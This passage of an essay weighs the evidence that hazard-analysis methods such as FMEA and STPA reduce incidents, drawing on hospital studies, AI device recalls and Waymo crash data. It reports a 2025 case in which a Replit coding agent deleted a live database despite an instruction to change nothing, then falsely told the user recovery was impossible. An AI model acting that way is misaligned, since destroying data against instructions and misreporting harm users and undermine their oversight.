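Rismani and colleagues' STPA of a sepsis warning includes a failure close to this one. They published it in 2024, three years after the first Michigan study, so it shows that STPA can describe the failure but not that it would have predicted it. Epic's risk analysis is not public. Neither Michigan study measured how many patients the model harmed.

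### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with a programming agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to his posts at the time, it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded.

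Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones and planned a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. No independent investigator has reported on the case. The agent's explanations, which Lemkin quoted, are not reliable evidence of why it acted as it did.

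An analyst doing an FMEA would almost certainly have listed the deletion, since deleting the wrong data is an obvious failure mode for any program with permission to delete. Lemkin's instruction was a weak safeguard because it relied on the agent to obey it. The false message about the backup is less obvious, but an analyst using STPA might have found it by asking where the user gets his feedback, because the agent that had caused the damage was also telling him whether he could repair it.

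In 2026, AI companies disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let agents reach the systems of real organisations during testing. Analysis of an agent should therefore start before its first test.

### How hindsight distorts the sorting

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of events with several possible outcomes. Those who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely than the others did, and they were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. An engineer who fills in an FMEA table after reading an accident report has the same problem. The row for a person under the car seems obvious now, but before October 2023 it would have been one of hundreds in the table.

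Listing the right failure mode would also not have been enough. The team behind the larger analysis of the Radiation Planning Assistant acted on only 21 of the 290 failure modes it listed. A reanalysis that finds a method could have identified the right failure mode still has to show that the team would have ranked it high enough to act on, given only what the team knew at the time. None of the reanalyses of these accidents does this.

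A fairer test would be to give the original design documents to analysts who have not heard of the accident and have them commit to the few changes they would make. This would be difficult for the Tempe crash, which most safety engineers know about, but easier for little-known outages inside companies.

The sorting is biased toward failures that companies foresaw. Two of the five groups, for failures that an analysis omitted or rated too low, are empty because placing a case in either requires the company's list, and none of these lists is public. Outsiders can sometimes prove from a training course or a software fix that a company knew of a danger, but they can hardly ever prove that nobody had thought of it. The cases with enough evidence to sort therefore make it look as if companies usually foresee their failures and then handle them badly. That may be true, but these seven entries would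 look much the same if nobody had thought of most of the failures in the "not public" group.

Investigators could reduce this bias by publishing the relevant pages of the hazard analysis with the date of each entry. In the school-bus case, the NTSB could state in its final report whether Waymo's analysis included the possibility of a remote worker giving the wrong answer and, if so, what score or safeguard the company had assigned to that failure before 12 January 2026.

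## Does analysis before deployment reduce incidents?

Accident reports can't show how often analysis prevents accidents, because prevented accidents are never investigated. Measuring this requires comparing systems with and without the analysis, or one system before and after it. According to *An STPA Primer* (2013), few of the traditional hazard analysis methods had been scientifically evaluated, although most were more than 50 years old. The primer promotes a rival method, but the hospital literature shows a similar lack of evaluation.

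### Finding problems, fixing them and preventing incidents

Hazard analysis reduces incidents only if it finds real problems, somebody fixes them, and those fixes prevent incidents. The National Academies list hazard analysis as the first of eight steps in a functional safety assessment, with mitigation, design, testing and monitoring coming later.

There is good evidence that analysis finds real problems. The four hospital FMEAs listed between 59% and 68% of the relevant incidents that staff reported, although in three of them the team may have remembered some of those incidents.

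There is also some evidence that people fix the problems they find through analysis. *Using prospective risk analysis tools to improve safety in pharmacy settings* (Stojkovic, Marinkovic and Manser, 2021) found that analyses of how pharmacies dispense medicines had led to corrective action. Fixes can be partial, though. After an FMEA of how its anaesthesia staff handle medicines, one hospital introduced five measures over 12 months, including having two people check infusions. The share of infusions checked by two people rose from 23% to only 59%.

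It is much less certain that this analysis reduces incidents, and some authors assume that it does. *Evaluating the application of failure mode and effects analysis technique* (Asgari Dastjerdi, Khorasani and colleagues, 2017), a review of 22 papers on hospital wards, starts from the premise that identifying errors and their causes is the best way to prevent them.

### Hospital errors before and after

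Of 39 published articles on FMEA in the handling of medicines, only a minority assessed the effects of the corrections. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a 2025 review of 18 studies in hospital care for children and adolescents, found such evaluations in ten. Most of these relied on audits, which can show whether staff follow a new procedure but not whether patients are safer. Only one used the number and type of incident reports. Several teams recalculated their RPNs, one by assuming that its countermeasures were already in place. The review nevertheless presents the 18 studies as evidence that the methods are effective.

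The hospital that analysed its anaesthesia medicines did count errors, and the median rate fell from 1.56 to 0.95 per 1,000 anaesthetics, a drop of 39%. Harmful errors also reached patients less often. Error reporting improved during the project, which should have raised the count, so the fall is probably real.

But there was no comparison group. Errors may have fallen because staff knew that someone was counting them, or because the project began after an unusually bad period. Even if the five measures caused the whole fall, the hospital might have chosen them without an FMEA, since clear labels on syringes are an obvious idea. To show that the analysis helped, researchers would need to compare the hospital with one that put the same effort into measures its staff had picked in an ordinary meeting.

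The effect of analysis is even harder to isolate when an organisation makes other changes at the same time. *Impact of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)*, a review of errors in chemotherapy, describes four studies in which errors fell where hospitals used FMEA alongside computerised ordering. Computerised ordering can reduce errors without FMEA, for example by rejecting impossible doses.

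Reducing errors also doesn't always reduce harm. After another hospital in that review introduced computerised ordering, errors in the prescription phase fell from 8.5% to 7.4%, but the rate of serious adverse events per patient per year hardly changed, from 7.5% to 7.4%. The hospital's clinical service centre was already stopping 99.92% of the errors from reaching patients.

Some governments have made such analysis compulsory for a whole industry. This provides more incidents to count, but other safety changes were made at the same time, so the effect of the analysis is hard to isolate. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Britain required offshore operators to submit a safety case, an evidence-based argument that an installation is acceptably safe. It also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator and required new emergency valves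 on pipelines. The US process safety rule of 1992 requires chemical plants to analyse hazards, but also to train staff, maintain equipment and investigate incidents.

A fall in accidents after such rules is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the analysis alone. When a rule follows a disaster, deaths would probably fall anyway, because the year of the disaster was exceptionally bad. A fairer evaluation would compare plants that store just over the amount of a chemical at which the rule applies with plants that store just under it, though it would still test everything the rule requires, not only the analysis.

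### Recalls of AI medical devices

Product recalls are the nearest thing to outcome data for AI components. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall database as of November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% came within a year of clearance.

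The researchers used FDA summaries to sort the devices by clinical validation: none reported, a test on existing data, or a prospective trial, which follows new patients. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 3% of validated devices were recalled, about 8% of the others would be.

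The finding is a reason to monitor devices more closely when they reach the market without published clinical evidence. It does not show that validation would have prevented the recalls, because the study compared devices at a single point in time and they differed in other ways. Companies that test carefully may also design carefully, and a summary may omit a test that took place. The analysis adjusted for clinical specialty, type of manufacturer and clearance date, but it split the dates into only two groups, 2020–2024 and earlier. A device cleared in 2012 was therefore in the same group as one cleared in 2019, although it had seven more years in which it could be recalled.

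The type of manufacturer mattered more than validation. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and their odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press for faster launches. These companies may also sell more units, so more users could notice a fault. Companies that monitor their products well may also recall more of them, in which case a recall would partly reflect diligence.

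The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026), examined 903 devices and had a similar result. Devices with missing information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. The two studies must cover many of the same devices, so the second adds less evidence than an independent sample would. Devices with a record of incorrect use had an estimated recall hazard 3.33 times as high as other devices, but the range of plausible values (0.97 to 10.71) includes 1, which would mean no difference.

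Neither study measures the effect of failure analysis. Validation measures how often the finished device is right on patients' data, but does not trace the causes or effects of its errors. Device makers follow ISO 14971, so nearly all of these devices presumably went through some form of risk analysis, whether or not they were later recalled. Without a comparison group of devices that had no risk analysis, the data can't show whether it helps.

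### What a good crash record shows

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers, published in September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo gives. To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had, Waymo used police-reported crashes in the same counties, gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raised the figure for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones. The comparison can't adjust for some factors, such as the time of day. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped.

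Still, the human benchmark for injury crashes would have to be more than five times too high to explain the whole difference. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo's cars, which had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

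This is strong evidence that the cars crash less than human drivers do. It does not show what the hazard analysis contributed, because the comparison is with human drivers, not with similar cars developed without the analysis. The driving software can't be drunk or distracted by a phone, and the cars have lidar. Waymo also chooses where they drive, tests them in simulation and changes the software after incidents. Any of these could account for most of the difference. Waymo calls the crash data retrospective and says it judges readiness by a separate safety case.

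The company could better estimate how much hazard analysis helps by recording whether each safeguard came from an analysis, a test or an incident. It could then replay recorded drives in simulation without the safeguards that came from analysis and count the additional collisions. The company might have added some of those safeguards anyway, so the count would be an upper estimate of the analysis's contribution on those drives.

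Crash statistics also omit dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Hatlestad (2026) recounts in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 after they had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones. The problem came back after the fix, and in November California barred the cars from its freeways. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the company told the regulator about 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Even if they had, the comparison would not have changed, because its benchmark excludes freeways.

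### Confidence without knowledge

Analysis may also do harm. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) argues that a safety activity can give people much more confidence than its findings justify. It examines four disasters or series of incidents, none involving AI.

In one case, a risk assessment underestimated how often the Boeing 787's batteries would fail. The battery's manufacturer drove a steel nail through one cell in a single documented test, and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells or start a fire. That conclusion influenced the assessment, which included a fault tree and an FMEA and put the chance that a cell would vent with smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Boeing and the US aviation regulator reviewed the work without finding the problem. Two batteries then failed within the first 52,000 flight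 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of even one such failure in that time would have been below 1 in 190,000.

In another case, the analysis dropped risks that people already knew about. When the Australian government began to subsidise home insulation in 2009, industry representatives warned officials about electrocution and the training of installers. These concerns faded over several weeks of risk workshops and were missing from the final risk register, and four installers later died.

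The same thing could happen with the shuttle. Its makers might retrain the detector, lower their risk scores, and then assign each supervisor twenty shuttles instead of five. If the lower scores reflect only the team's optimism, the street would be more dangerous than before the FMEA.

Rae and Alexander chose accidents in which mistaken beliefs about safety had played a part, so their cases show that false assurance occurs but not how often. They also accept that trying to demonstrate safety can expose real faults in a design. A harder problem is that an analysis that misses a danger can reassure everybody just as a sound analysis of a safe system can. Rae and Alexander relied on hindsight to identify the analyses that had missed a danger.

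A planted-error test could help to show, before deployment, whether the analysts' approval is reliable. The shuttle's makers could put a known flaw, such as a "proceed" command that never expires, into a copy of the design and give it to analysts who have not seen the original. If the analysts approve the copy, their approval of the real design is weak evidence that it is safe.

Defenders of the methods reply that prevented failures leave no record. That is often true, and it explains why evidence is scarce, but it doesn't show that the methods work. A safe design can run without incident even if the analysis of it was useless. The argument also applies only to failures that the designers have eliminated altogether, because a system can log the ones that a safeguard stops during operation.

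Their better argument is that a flaw takes little work to fix while the design exists only on paper, as with Google's road closures. Suppose that an analysis and the resulting changes take 100 hours of engineers' time, and an outage does harm equivalent to 2,000 hours. The analysis then breaks even if it prevents one outage for every 20 designs. A company can reasonably go ahead on weak evidence when the threshold is that low. The case is less clear for an analysis that occupies a dozen specialists for months, and any false confidence it creates also counts against it.

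### How many incidents a trial would need

Suppose that researchers compare two fleets that drive the same number of hours, one with the analysis and one without. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power, and accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none. If the analysis reduces incidents to a fraction r of their former number, and incidents occur independently, the fleet without the analysis must expect about

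(1.96 + 0.84)² / (2 × (1 − √r)²)

incidents. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True reduction | Incidents expected without the analysis | Incidents expected with it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 46 | 23 |
| 20% | 352 | 281 |

If a shuttle seriously injures someone once per million hours (an invented rate), a fleet of 1,000 driving 4 million hours a year will injure four people a year. The fleet would take more than 11 years to reach 46 injuries, and a second fleet of the same size would have to run alongside it. By then the makers would have replaced the software many times. Researchers could count hard stops or near misses instead, but they would have to show that these rise and fall with injuries. In the chemotherapy example, errors did not rise and fall with harm.

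A bigger fleet would not solve the problem, because all 1,000 shuttles share one design and one analysis. If they did better than the other fleet, their makers might simply have had better engineers. The researchers therefore need many separately designed products. Let c be the standard deviation of the products' true incident rates divided by their mean. Even with unlimited driving, each group needs about

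1 + 7.84 × c² × (1 + r²) / (1 − r)²

products. To detect a halving, that means 11 products per group if c is 0.5, and about 40 if c is 1. It would be hard to find 80 makers of driverless shuttles, and harder to find 40 willing to skip the analysis. Where the law requires one, researchers can only test an addition to the usual analysis, such as a second method or a second team, and the effect of an addition is probably smaller.

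A large software company is better placed to detect an effect. Suppose it has 40 teams with similar services and introduces STPA to 20 randomly chosen teams this year and the other 20 next year. If c is 0.5, the company could detect a halving of outages in the first year, provided the teams still waiting had about five outages each, or 100 in total.

### A study with registered predictions

The same company could also test which method helps engineers foresee more failures. Before each of the 40 services goes live, two pairs of engineers analyse it separately, one using FMEA and the other STPA, with the methods assigned at random. Each pair lists the 20 failures it considers most important, with a cause and a safeguard for each, so that neither can win by writing a longer list. An outsider dates the lists and locks them. The developers receive both lists and fix what they choose.

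After the release, the company records every outage and every time a safeguard stopped one. Neither record will include failures that the developers prevented by changing the design, so the developers also note which entries in the analysis led to design changes.

An editor then rewrites all the entries in one format, because a phrase such as "unsafe control action" would reveal the method. Two raters, who aren't told which method produced an entry or who wrote it, decide separately for each incident whether the entry describes it and whether the proposed safeguard would have stopped it. The editor also mixes in entries from other services' lists. The more of these added entries the raters match to the incidents, the more of the apparent successes come from vague wording.

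Only incidents that appear on one list but not the other help compare the methods. If 30% of incidents appear only on the STPA list and 15% only on the FMEA list, the company needs about 150 incidents for the same 80% power, assuming the incidents are independent. The hospital in Erlangen collected 133 relevant reports in 15 months, so 40 services could plausibly produce enough incidents in a year or two. The locked lists would also show how many outages came from problems that someone had predicted but the developers had decided not to fix.
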